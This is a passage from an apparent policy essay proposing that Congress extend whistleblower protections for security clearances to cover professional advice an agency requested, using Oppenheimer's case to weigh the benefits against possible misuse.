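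Congress could close part of this gap by extending the law on whistleblowers' clearances, which protects reports of wrongdoing, to cover professional advice that an agency had asked for, whether or not the advice accused anyone. The agency would have to show that it would have revoked the clearance even without the advice. This protection would work only if reviewers deferred less to the agency than they do now. Some advisers with real security problems would use it to delay their cases, and an adviser with a record like Oppenheimer's might still lose. But an adviser with a clean record would be much harder to remove as a security risk for saying that a test had gone badly.
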